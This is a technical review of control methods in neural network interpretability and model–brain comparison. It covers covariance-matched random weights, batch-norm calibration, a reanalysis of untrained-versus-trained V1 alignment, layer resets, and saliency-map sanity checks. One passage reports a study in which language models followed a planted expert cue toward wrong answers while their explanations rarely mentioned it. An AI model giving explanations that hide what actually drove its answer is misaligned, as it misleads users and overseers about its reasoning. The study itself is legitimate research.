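A covariance-matched control can therefore contain a lot of information about natural images but very little about the labels. If a trained network beats a fresh initialization but not this control, training may have mainly adapted its weights to the statistics of its inputs. A network trained on the same images with random labels would help test that.

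### Size in one layer, covariance in the others

Yu and Guth tested the effects of weight size and covariance in one series of experiments. They pretrained a network to memorize one set of random labels and then measured how long it took to memorize another. Training accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and they defined the training time as the time at which the curve is steepest.

After a warm-up of about five passes through the data, each further pass of pretraining saved about one pass of later training. This was roughly true even when the two stages used different photographs. Pretraining on random pixels also helped, and for a range of pretraining times it saved more passes than it took. The benefit disappeared if the labels changed on every pass, but a weaker benefit remained if the random images did, even though the network saw each image only once and never did better than chance.

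Yu and Guth tested which weights produced the benefit by keeping one type at its pretrained values and returning the rest to their initial values. The batch normalization weights alone preserved almost none of the benefit, while the final layer and the convolutional layers each preserved a substantial part. Yu and Guth then rescaled the kept weights to their initial norm. This removed the final layer's benefit, which had therefore come entirely from the growth in norm. The convolutional layers kept nearly all of their benefit after pretraining on random labels but only some of it after pretraining on random pixels, so growth in norm also contributed in the random-pixel case.

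The final experiment split each convolutional matrix into its singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. The covariance depends only on S and V, because

C = V S² Vᵀ / n

Replacing S and V with their initial values while keeping the trained U removed all of the benefit. Replacing U while keeping S and V preserved some of it, but only when Yu and Guth also aligned the layers. For about the first ten passes of pretraining, keeping only the covariance worked better than keeping the full convolutional weights. After that, the benefit of the covariance leveled off, while the benefit of the full weights kept growing. The covariance therefore explains only part of what the convolutional layers stored, and the rest depends on how U fits with S and V.

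Yu and Guth got similar results when they used newly drawn weights instead of the initial ones. The benefit of random pixels also counts against Maennel and colleagues' explanation, because random pixels share no principal directions with photographs. Yu and Guth tested one architecture on one set of photographs and measured learning speed, so the share of the effect due to scale may differ for other networks and readouts. But their experiments show that scale can account for the whole effect in one layer and almost none of it in another, so it makes sense to match each layer separately and report how much its norm changed.

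### What a covariance-matched control can test

The covariance-matched control keeps the covariance that training produced, so it is too strict for testing the claim that training mattered. In the invented example, a probe scores 82% on the trained network and 75% on an untrained one. Suppose it scores 77% with moment-matched weights and 81% with covariance-matched ones. Of the 7 points that training added, matching the scale of the weights recovers 2 and matching the covariance recovers another 4, which leaves a gap of only 1 point over the covariance-matched control.

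The same 1-point gap is the right measure for a claim about structure beyond covariance, such as the claim that training turned individual units into detectors for particular objects. The covariance-matched layer amplifies the same input directions as the trained layer but mixes them randomly within each unit. If its best unit picks out faces as well as the best trained unit does, training didn't need to shape units individually to produce that selectivity. This test compares single units, so it can show a gap even where a linear probe on the whole layer can't.

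Covariance-matched weights stay closer to the trained weights when a layer has fewer units. The final layer in Yu and Guth's network has 512 inputs and only 10 units, so each covariance-matched unit is a random mixture of the 10 trained ones. In a layer with a single unit, covariance matching multiplies the trained weights by a random number, which changes only their sign and overall size.

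## Matching the statistics of the activations

Random weights can have the same covariance as the trained ones and still produce very different activations. If a layer's inputs have mean m and covariance matrix K, a unit with weights w has these statistics before any nonlinear step:

mean = w·m

variance = wᵀKw

A unit's activation statistics depend on the layers below as well as on its own weights. Suppose a unit has weights (1, 1) on two inputs with variance 1. If the trained layers below give those inputs a correlation of 0.9, the unit's variance is 3.8. If random layers leave them uncorrelated, the variance is 2. With weights of (1, −1), which have the same norm, the correlated inputs would give a variance of 0.2. These differences accumulate with depth because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

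Researchers can adjust the random network until its activations have suitable means and variances, or randomize the trained network's activations directly.

### How activation statistics affect a score

Some changes to a layer's activations change the layer's score without adding or removing information. This table assumes that the linear readouts have an intercept and that RSA uses a rank correlation.

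| Change to the activations | Linear probe, no penalty | Ridge regression, fixed penalty | RSA, Euclidean distance | RSA, correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all units by one positive constant | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply each unit by its own positive constant | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Add a different constant to each unit | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
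| Rotate the whole pattern | Same | Same | Same | Usually changes slightly |

Standardizing each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 across the inputs removes the effects in the first three rows.

Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns. It doesn't depend on the average level of each pattern, but it does depend on the average level of each unit. If some units are always more active than others, that difference appears in every pattern, and the correlation between two patterns partly reflects how strong it is in each.

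For example, suppose the activation pattern for an image is a·p + c. The profile p is the same for every image and has length 1, while the amplitude a varies. The image's content, c, has length 5 and is at right angles to p, and both p and c average zero across the units. Half the images have high contrast and an amplitude of 10, and the rest have low contrast and an amplitude of 5. Two high-contrast images with unrelated content have a correlation of 100/125, or 0.80. Two low-contrast images whose contents have a correlation of 0.5 have an overall correlation of (25 + 12.5)/50, or 0.75, so the unrelated pair looks more similar than the related one. Centering each unit subtracts the average pattern, 7.5·p, and the correlations become 0.20 for the unrelated pair and 0.60 for the related one.

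### Effective dimension

A few dominant directions can also determine a score. Effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, measures how evenly the variance is spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix K, which are the variances along its principal directions, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) defines it as

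D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ² = Tr(K)² / Tr(K²)

Tr(K) is the sum of K's diagonal entries, so the second form doesn't require eigenvalues. If 100 directions have equal variance, D is 100. If one direction has half the total variance and the other 99 share the rest equally, D is about 4.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes this centered measure from an uncentered one, which leaves each unit's mean in the data. If the variance is equal in 100 directions but the squared length of the mean pattern is nine times the total variance, the centered dimension is 100 and the uncentered one is about 1.2. With n inputs, the centered dimension can't exceed n − 1. A fair comparison between two networks uses the same inputs and the same number of units.

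A control with a low effective dimension (D) gives a regression fewer useful directions, as happened with the permuted audio networks. But two representations with the same D can still differ, because D measures how many directions dominate, not which ones.

### Calibrating a random network

A batch normalization layer stores a mean m and variance v for each unit during training. When researchers evaluate the network, the layer uses these values to compute

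y = γ(x − m)/√v + β

where training sets γ and β. (A tiny constant added to v prevents division by zero.) In a freshly initialized network, m and β are 0 while v and γ are 1, so the layer does almost nothing. An untrained network in evaluation mode therefore has practically no normalization, while the trained network it is compared with does.

Calibration fills in the missing statistics without training the network. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, did it as follows:

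1. Switch the normalization layers to training mode so that they collect statistics.
2. Run 50 batches of images through the network without updating any weights.
3. Store the average mean and variance, with every batch counting equally.
4. Switch back to evaluation mode and check that the convolutional weights are identical to the originals, bit for bit.

Before calibration, the stored variances in the network's three convolutional blocks were wrong by factors of 7, 37 and 202.

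Calibration sets each unit's mean and variance to standard values, which may differ from those in the trained network because training also changes γ and β. It doesn't match the correlations between units. If a ReLU follows the normalization, the activations that reach the readout have nonzero means again. Calibration also doesn't apply to layer normalization, which most transformers use, because layer normalization computes its statistics separately for each input.

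Researchers should keep the calibration images separate from the test images and report which calibration images they used. Leutenegger's networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide but tested on images 224 pixels wide. Calibrating at 32 pixels lowered the untrained network's RSA score by 0.014 to 0.019, and calibrating at 224 pixels by 0.003 to 0.009. These effects are large relative to the uncalibrated network's score of 0.053.

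### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Several researchers have reported that untrained networks resemble the visual cortex as closely as trained ones do. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) used RSA to compare networks with the brain responses of 15 adults to 92 images. An AlexNet variant with random weights matched the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition, better than the trained standard AlexNet did. Training improved the standard network's match but worsened the variant's. Unlike the standard network, the variant had batch normalization and a fixed edge-detecting filter at its input. Truzzi and Cusack don't state how they set the random network's normalization statistics.

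The more recent dispute is about V1, the primary visual cortex. Leutenegger cites Truzzi and Cusack as having found an advantage for untrained networks there, although they measured the inferior temporal cortex. He also cites *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, a 2025 paper by Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner. In their 2025 commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce wrote that convolutional networks may reflect the brain's principles of visual processing even before training.

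Leutenegger first reported such an advantage himself, in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026). The trained network classified 75% of its own test images correctly and the untrained one 10%, which is chance for ten categories. Yet the untrained network matched V1 better. With correlation distance, its RSA score was 0.053 and the trained network's was 0.023, a difference of 0.030 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.042). The brain data were functional MRI scans from the THINGS collection, covering three people who each saw 720 images of objects.

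With statistics calibrated at the test resolution, the untrained network was still ahead by 0.022 to 0.027, so Leutenegger concluded that missing normalization wasn't the cause of its lead. However, it was hard to explain why calibrating on the test images themselves, which made the stored statistics almost exactly right, lowered the score more than any other calibration did.

### The lead reverses under ridge regression

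Leutenegger (2026) then reanalyzed the data in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* and withdrew the claim. Using a method he had fixed in advance, he fitted a ridge regression to predict each voxel, or small region of the scan, from the first block's activations. The trained network now did better in all five pairs of networks. Its lead was 0.021 when the regression used each channel's average over the image, and 0.045 when it used averages over an 8 × 8 grid.

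He tested two untrained networks with identical weights, one with uncalibrated batch normalization and the other with statistics calibrated on 32-pixel training images. Neither architecture nor learning could therefore explain a difference between them. In the first of the three people, the two networks' RSA scores differed by 0.047. The uncalibrated network beat the trained one by only 0.028 in that person, so the choice of normalization statistics changed the score more than training appeared to. The calibrated network scored lower than the uncalibrated one on average across the three people. If it also did so in this person, it was about 0.019 behind the trained network.

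In the same person, the two untrained networks' ridge regression scores differed by only 0.002, and the uncalibrated network scored 0.029 below the trained one. The regression standardizes every feature, which removes most of what calibration changes. When Leutenegger also standardized each channel before RSA, the difference between the two untrained networks fell to 0.002, and the uncalibrated network went from leading the trained one to trailing it by 0.015.

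### The role of uncentered responses

Leutenegger traced the untrained network's higher RSA score to the brain data. He had standardized each voxel over all 9,840 of a person's trials, but the 720 test images came from a single scanning session. Each voxel's average response in that session therefore remained in the data, so all the brain patterns shared a profile like p in the example above. Subtracting the session average reduced the untrained network's lead from +0.030 to +0.005.

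He then predicted that leaving such a profile in a second dataset would create the same advantage there, and recorded this prediction before loading the raw responses. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains scans of eight people, who each saw the same 515 images three times. This table shows the untrained network's lead in both datasets, with negative values where the trained network was ahead:

| Readout and treatment of the data | THINGS | Natural Scenes |
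|---|---|---|
| RSA, raw brain responses | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| RSA, responses standardized over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| RSA, responses standardized within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| RSA, raw responses, network units standardized | +0.002 | −0.004 |
| Ridge regression, averages over a 4 × 4 grid | −0.043 | −0.054 |

The prediction held for all eight people. Standardizing over all sessions was enough in the Natural Scenes Dataset because the images were spread over 30 sessions, so no single session's profile remained. Ridge regression isn't affected because its intercept absorbs a constant response in each voxel.

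The untrained network scored higher than the trained one because the shared profile dominated its patterns, as it did the brain's. An image's amplitude is how strongly the response to it follows this profile, and in V1 it depended mainly on the image's contrast. The two networks matched the brain's amplitudes about equally well, but amplitude accounted for much more of the differences between the untrained network's patterns. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, those differences correlated at 0.56 with the ones amplitude alone would produce, compared with 0.21 for the trained network and 0.88 for the raw brain responses. Removing the amplitude structure from the networks and the brain changed the untrained network's lead from +0.116 to −0.009.

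This also helps explain why the earlier calibration test was misleading. Calibration acts before the ReLU, so the calibrated network's channels still had different positive averages at the readout. Standardizing the units immediately before RSA would have been a better test.

Leutenegger also compared 28 combinations of distance measure and standardization. In THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, clearly behind in 9 and neither in 14. With the Natural Scenes Dataset's usual standardization within sessions, it was clearly ahead in none and clearly behind in 13. The untrained network still led by 0.023 in THINGS with Euclidean distance, which a shared profile does not affect, and this lead remains unexplained. It did not lead with Euclidean distance in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

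### A baseline that beat every network

A much simpler model, using only a brightness map and a local contrast map of each image, predicted V1 responses better than any of the networks tested with ridge regression. In THINGS, the averages of the two maps gave a median correlation of 0.081 between predicted and actual responses, compared with 0.064 for the trained network and 0.043 for the untrained one, each with 32 features. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, with the maps averaged over a 4 × 4 grid, the simpler model scored 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained network 0.342. The simpler model did worse than both networks in a region that responds to objects.

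The trained network's lead over the untrained one at V1 is therefore weak evidence that training produced brain-like processing. The lead might mean only that the trained network's features make brightness and contrast easier to read. An untrained control can't rule this out, but a simple image baseline can show how little either network adds beyond it.

The study has one author, scans of 11 people and a small main network, and 24 of its 88 advance predictions failed. Its explanation of the original +0.030 is convincing because the advantage appeared in a second dataset when the profile was left in and disappeared when the profile was removed. But Leutenegger didn't reanalyze Truzzi and Cusack's data, and his results for V1 don't show whether their result has the same cause.

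### Gaussian surrogates

Researchers can also generate artificial activations as a control instead of running a random network. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham developed this idea for brain recordings in 2017. They asked whether patterns in the activity of many neurons were more than a by-product of simpler features, such as the mean activity and the correlations across neurons, times and experimental conditions. They generated surrogate datasets that kept those features but were otherwise random.

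For a layer with mean activation μ and covariance K, a simple version draws

h′ = μ + K^½ z

where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. The surrogate has the same means, variances, dominant directions and effective dimension as the trained layer, up to sampling error. It loses any structure that means and covariances don't capture, such as clusters.

Suppose the trained activations along one direction form two clusters, centered at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 10, so the surrogate has a single broad cluster with a standard deviation of 3.16. About 2% of the trained activations lie within 1 of the midpoint, compared with 25% of the surrogate's. A claim that the layer separates its inputs into two groups would pass this test. If the layer's activations were normally distributed, a clustering algorithm might still divide them into two groups,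 but it would do the same to the surrogate.

This control is far too weak for a claim that a probe can decode something. The surrogate activations don't depend on the inputs, so a probe can only perform at chance, as with the random vectors in the study of BERT and storytelling. One solution is to draw each category's activations separately, using that category's mean and covariance. A probe can then decode the categories, and the comparison tests whether anything beyond each category's mean and covariance affects the probe's score.

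### Covariance-matched directions

Matching covariance is also useful when a researcher intervenes on a network. Suppose changing the activations along a certain direction changes the output. To show that this direction is special, the researcher has to compare it with random ones. But a direction drawn uniformly at random is usually a poor control, because the activations hardly vary along it. A covariance-matched direction is

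r = K^½ z / ‖K^½ z‖

The variance of the activations along a uniformly random direction averages Tr(K)/d, where K is their covariance matrix and d is the number of dimensions. The variance along a covariance-matched direction is roughly Tr(K)/D, where D is the effective dimension. In a layer with 1,000 units and an effective dimension of 10, the variance is about 100 times as large along covariance-matched directions as along uniformly random ones.

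Even these directions can be too weak a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This cue made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models used information about the cue when explaining themselves.

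In one model, a fitted direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. For all three random seeds, intervening along it affected the explanation stage more than intervening along covariance-matched random directions did. But Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the cue labels and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. This direction couldn't represent the cue's identity, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of similar size. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the cue's identity, perhaps from the kind of direction that the fitting procedure tends to find. The scrambled direction is a better control than the random ones because it comes from the same fitting procedure.

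Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each intervention changes the activations. Two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes. For example, if the intervention removes a direction from the activations, the size of the edit is the size of the activation along that direction, which is usually larger for a direction with more variance.

### Random rotations

A random rotation replaces a trained layer's activations h with Qh, where Q is a random matrix that preserves all lengths and angles. It keeps everything that a linear probe can decode, because for any probe weights w

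w·h = (Qw)·(Qh)

A probe on the rotated activations can use the weights Qw and make exactly the same predictions. The rotated activations are therefore useless as a control for testing whether training made information linearly readable, since the gap between them and the original activations would be zero even if training had produced all of that readability. The rotation also preserves Euclidean distances and the effective dimension.

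The rotation destroys the role of individual units. Suppose each of a layer's 100 units responds to a different feature, and the features are independent and have equal variance. After a random rotation, every unit responds to a mixture of all 100 features. Each feature's highest correlation with any single unit falls from 1 to about 0.27, but a linear probe can still recover the feature perfectly.

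*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) used this control to test whether single units in image networks detect recognizable concepts. It compared where each unit was active with where labeled objects, parts, textures and colors appeared in the images. After a random rotation, far fewer concepts had a matching unit, although the layer was just as useful for classifying images. The matches therefore depended on the particular units that training had produced, not only on the information in the layer.

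A rotation applied after a ReLU can also produce negative activations, which the original units never have. This alone may lower a measure that depends on units being inactive for most inputs, so it helps to set each unit's threshold separately, for example by counting only its highest 1% of activations.

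## Randomizing one layer at a time

A claim about a particular layer needs a control that changes only that layer. Whole-network controls can show that a network learned something from training, but not which layers it relies on for that. Researchers use four operations to examine layers more closely.

| Operation | What happens to the weights | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialization | One layer returns to its own step-0 values | Training gave this layer something the network needs |
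| Re-randomization | One layer gets a new random draw | The network depends on this layer's particular weights, learned or not |
| Independent randomization | Each layer in turn gets a new draw while all the others keep their trained weights | A score or an explanation depends on that layer |
| Cascading randomization | The output layer gets a new draw, then the layer below it as well, and so on until the whole network is random | An explanation depends on the learned weights at all |

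Independent randomization applies re-randomization to every layer, one at a time. The term usually appears in tests of explanations rather than of accuracy. Papers use "randomized" less consistently. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) calls a layer randomized when it has been reset to its initial value, while *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers by shuffling their trained weights.

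### Layers that can return to their starting weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, compared the first two operations on a network with three hidden layers and a final classifying layer. The network was trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Re-randomizing any one layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Re-initializing the first layer, which returns it to its starting weights, also hurt accuracy badly, but re-initializing any one of the other layers hurt it little. The paper calls a layer critical if re-initializing it badly hurts performance and ambient if it doesn't. The 2022 version uses "robust" instead of "ambient".

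Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated the comparison on 100 networks with five hidden layers, which averaged 96.8% on MNIST. These are the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Layer | Re-initialized | Re-randomized |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| Second | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| Third | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 87.4 |
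| Fifth | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| Output | 7.0 | 86.8 |

A drop of 87 points leaves accuracy at about 10%, which is chance for ten digits. Accuracy makes the middle layers look slightly less important than they are. Re-initializing the fourth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised the loss by 0.32, more than re-initializing the second layer did. The network still usually picked the right digit, but probably with less confidence.

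Zhang and colleagues also found that how far a layer's weights moved during training didn't predict whether the layer was critical. In wider networks, resetting the layers above the first hurt performance less, presumably because the first layer could learn enough by itself and random features were sufficient for the rest.

### Why the two operations disagree

Each layer learns to use the outputs of the layers below it. If a lower layer changes little during training, or changes in ways that don't matter much, the layers above it learn to use the features that its starting weights produce. Re-initialization restores those features, whereas re-randomization replaces them with different ones that the layers above can't use.

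Suppose a network has to decide whether x₁ is greater than x₂. Its lower layer starts with two units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and training leaves it unchanged. The next layer learns to compute h₁ − h₂ and answer yes if the result is positive. Re-initializing the lower layer to its starting weights leaves accuracy at 100%. If a new random draw instead gives h₁ = x₂ and h₂ = x₁, the next layer computes x₂ − x₁ and gets every answer wrong. Over many random draws, accuracy averages 50%. Yet the redrawn lower layer passes on both inputs as well as the original did, and retraining the next layer would bring accuracy back to 100%.

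Because of this mismatch, someone who only re-randomized the lower layer in the example would conclude that the network depended on what the layer had learned, even though it had learned nothing. Re-randomization is a poor control for that claim because it also removes the fit between the layer and its neighbors. Re-initialization is better, but the layers above adapted to the trained version of the layer, so some of the 39.9-point drop for the first MNIST layer may also come from mismatch. A large drop after re-initialization is therefore harder to interpret than a small one, which is good evidence that the network didn't need the layer's training.

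A probe fitted directly to the randomized layer avoids the problem because it can adapt to the new features. A probe on a later layer is still affected, because the trained layers in between receive unfamiliar inputs. The alignment step that Guth and colleagues used can also reduce the mismatch. Another option is to freeze the layer at its random starting weights and train the rest of the network, which tests whether the layer needed to be trained.

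### Skip connections

In a ResNet, most layers belong to residual blocks. A block computes F(x) from its input x and outputs x + F(x). The path that carries x unchanged is called a skip connection. Suppose x has length 10 and the learned F(x) has length 1, at right angles to x. If we replace F(x) with a random vector of the same length, at right angles to both x and F(x), the cosine between the old and new outputs is 0.99. Without the skip connection, it would be 0.

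Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated re-randomization. The final classification layer, which has no skip connection, tolerated only re-initialization. The first block of each stage was more often critical than other blocks. It changes the size of the representation, so its skip connection can't pass the input through unchanged.

The table gives error rates in percent. The third column is the average error when one block is reset at a time, excluding the first block of each stage. The last two columns show networks trained with all the same blocks that were reset frozen at their starting weights, and networks trained without those blocks.

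| Dataset and network | Fully trained | One block re-initialized | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

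Re-initializing one block of ResNet-152 at a time raises its ImageNet error by 0.68 points on average. Training the network with all of those blocks frozen at their random initial values raises the error by 4 points, and leaving the blocks out raises it by almost 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random blocks help maintain accuracy. This holds for the two deeper networks, but ResNet-50 did worse with the frozen blocks than without them.

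Single-layer resets can also make layers look less important than they are. Zhang and colleagues called a layer ambient if resetting it alone did little harm, but when they reset all of a network's ambient layers together, performance was poor. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting everything above the first layer failed, although each of those layers was ambient. Resetting alternate layers worked much better. If two layers can each make up for the loss of the other, both will look dispensable in single-layer tests. A single-layer result therefore supports a claim about one layer given the rest of the network, not a claim that several layers learned nothing useful.

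### Speech, vision and language models

In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) reset layers in Conformers, speech-recognition transformers with added convolutions. They trained models of three sizes, from 10 million to 119 million parameters, five times each. All three sizes had ambient layers, and the larger models had more. Re-initialization usually gave only slightly fewer word errors than re-randomization, and much the same layers were critical under both. This is very different from the result for the MNIST networks. Skip connections, which Conformers have around each module, are a likely reason.

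Normalization complicates these experiments. Zhou and colleagues found that Conformers with batch normalization tolerated resets less well than those with group normalization. Group normalization computes its mean and variance from the current input, so it can adjust to a randomized layer, while batch normalization keeps using the trained layer's stored values. For example, if a unit's stored variance is 0.01 and its random replacement has a variance of 1, the normalized activations have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues left batch normalization out of their main experiments but report that the pattern of ambient and critical layers was still pronounced when they used it.

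In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) re-randomized individual layers in 50 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways on practically the same data. They left the batch normalization layers unchanged "to avoid signal propagation issues", which is reasonable because resetting them would have changed the scale of the signal throughout the network. But the averages stored in these layers become outdated when another layer is randomized, which may make some layers look more critical than they are. Recalibrating the averages after each randomization would show how much difference this makes.

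Gavrikov and colleagues measured a layer's criticality as the cosine distance between the network's output probabilities before and after randomizing that layer, which let them detect changes that left accuracy the same. No layer was unimportant in every model. One convolutional layer in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a model trained with PixMix, a method that alters the training images. Adversarial training, which uses images modified to fool the network, made early layers more critical, and stronger modifications had a larger effect. Several self-supervised methods, which learn without labels, produced many unimportant layers in the later stages. Researchers therefore can't infer a layer's importance from the architecture alone. A single random draw isn't enough either, because random variation was large for a few layers, with standard errors of up to 45%.

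In the most recent evidence on transformers, Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomized each layer of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large ten times and often found a negligible effect on the prediction of Wikipedia text. Re-randomization also did little harm at many layers of a vision transformer, and less than in a ResNet-34. This fits the finding in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) that vision transformers can lose almost any single layer without much harm, because a layer that adds only a small random contribution to its skip connection is similar to a layer that has been removed. The original starting weights weren't available for most of these models, so Mason-Williams and colleagues could both re-randomize layers and reset them to their starting weights only in Pythia-1B.

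The experiments tested the claim that a well-trained layer has a spectrum whose tail exponent α lies between 2 and 6. In the MNIST networks, re-initializing an ambient layer often moved α far outside that range with little effect on accuracy. This alone is a weak objection to the claim, because the re-initialized layer really is untrained. A stronger objection is that many re-randomized layers had an α of about 5 even though re-randomizing them reduced the network to chance accuracy. An α between 2 and 6 therefore doesn't show that a layer's weights were learned or that they suit the rest of the network.

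### Testing saliency maps

Randomization can also test methods for explaining networks. A saliency map shows which pixels of an image drove a network's output. The simplest one is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score S for a class changes when a pixel x changes slightly.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a map that doesn't change when the weights do can't be explaining what the network learned. They applied cascading and independent randomization to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks trained on digits and clothing. They then compared each new map with the original in four ways:

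- Spearman rank correlation between the pixel values, keeping their signs
- the same correlation between absolute values
- SSIM, an index of structural similarity that compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches
- the correlation between HOG features, which summarize the directions of edges.

| Method | How it makes a map | Result under randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | Changed |
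| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Almost unchanged |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Almost unchanged |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients summed over scaled versions of the image, times the pixel's value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

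The results for the last two methods depend on the similarity measure. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 10. With a trained gradient of (3, −2, 1, 2), gradient × input gives (0, 0, 1, 20). With a random gradient of (−1, 4, −2, −1), it gives (0, 0, −2, −10). The rank correlation between the absolute values is 1, because both maps rank the pixels in the same order, but the rank correlation between the signed values is −1. Over many random gradients, the signed correlation would average about zero, while the absolute correlation would stay high because the image determines much of the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed this effect of multiplying by the input. They also found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

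Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like guided backpropagation maps. They also analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern tends to change at an edge, so edges can appear in the map even with random weights. When they trained networks on randomly permuted labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

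Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and another method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to use the gradients for every label and set irrelevant pixels to zero, and both then passed. The paper calls for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

### Why a faithful map should change only partly

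Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly in cascading tests, but they do better than gradient methods in occlusion tests. An occlusion test blurs the regions that a map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. Binder and colleagues explain the contradiction as follows:

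1. When only the top layers are random, the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g the randomized upper part.
2. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g does. A faithful map must give the pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization.
3. Large activations in φ tend to dominate the output even through random weights. If two equally large groups of units feed into one unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger contribution in the positive direction.
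4. Skip connections carry part of the signal around the randomized layers, so that part of the explanation should stay the same.
5. A faithful map should therefore keep some similarity to the original. A map that changes completely may contain more noise.

In one experiment, they randomized everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, an image classifier without skip connections. As the argument predicts, LRP still highlighted features such as the face and the outline of the fish in a photograph of a man holding a fish, while the lake remained irrelevant.

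They also proved that SSIM rewards noise. Part of the index is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of corresponding patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, this part is smallest when it is zero. Two maps of unrelated random noise therefore look like an excellent response to randomization. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage in the test.

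The argument about intact lower layers is convincing for the early steps of a cascade, but it can't explain similarity that remains at the end, when the lower layers are random too. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps were almost unchanged even then, so their evidence against the method also comes from fully randomized networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which the maps changed substantially when the classifying layer was randomized but changed little more as the cascade continued downward. Intact lower layers are therefore unlikely to account for all the similarity that remained.

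Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations. They object to ranking methods by how much their explanations change, and recommend using the test only to check whether there is any effect. They suggest leaving out pixels to which φ doesn't respond and the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They also suggest that randomizing from the bottom up might help.

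### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried the bottom-up order on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy fell to chance as soon as one layer was random. But the maps changed faster from the bottom up, and the differences between methods were smaller. Guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost insensitive to randomizing the top layers, responded much more. This is another example of mismatch, because randomizing the final layer destroys accuracy but leaves every feature below it intact. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a map should change.

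Both orders end with a fully random network, so changing the order can't show whether a map depends on the learned weights at all. Hedström and colleagues proposed two further changes. Their smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. Averaging made gradient methods look less sensitive to randomization, but the largest difference in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise explained only a small part of the differences.

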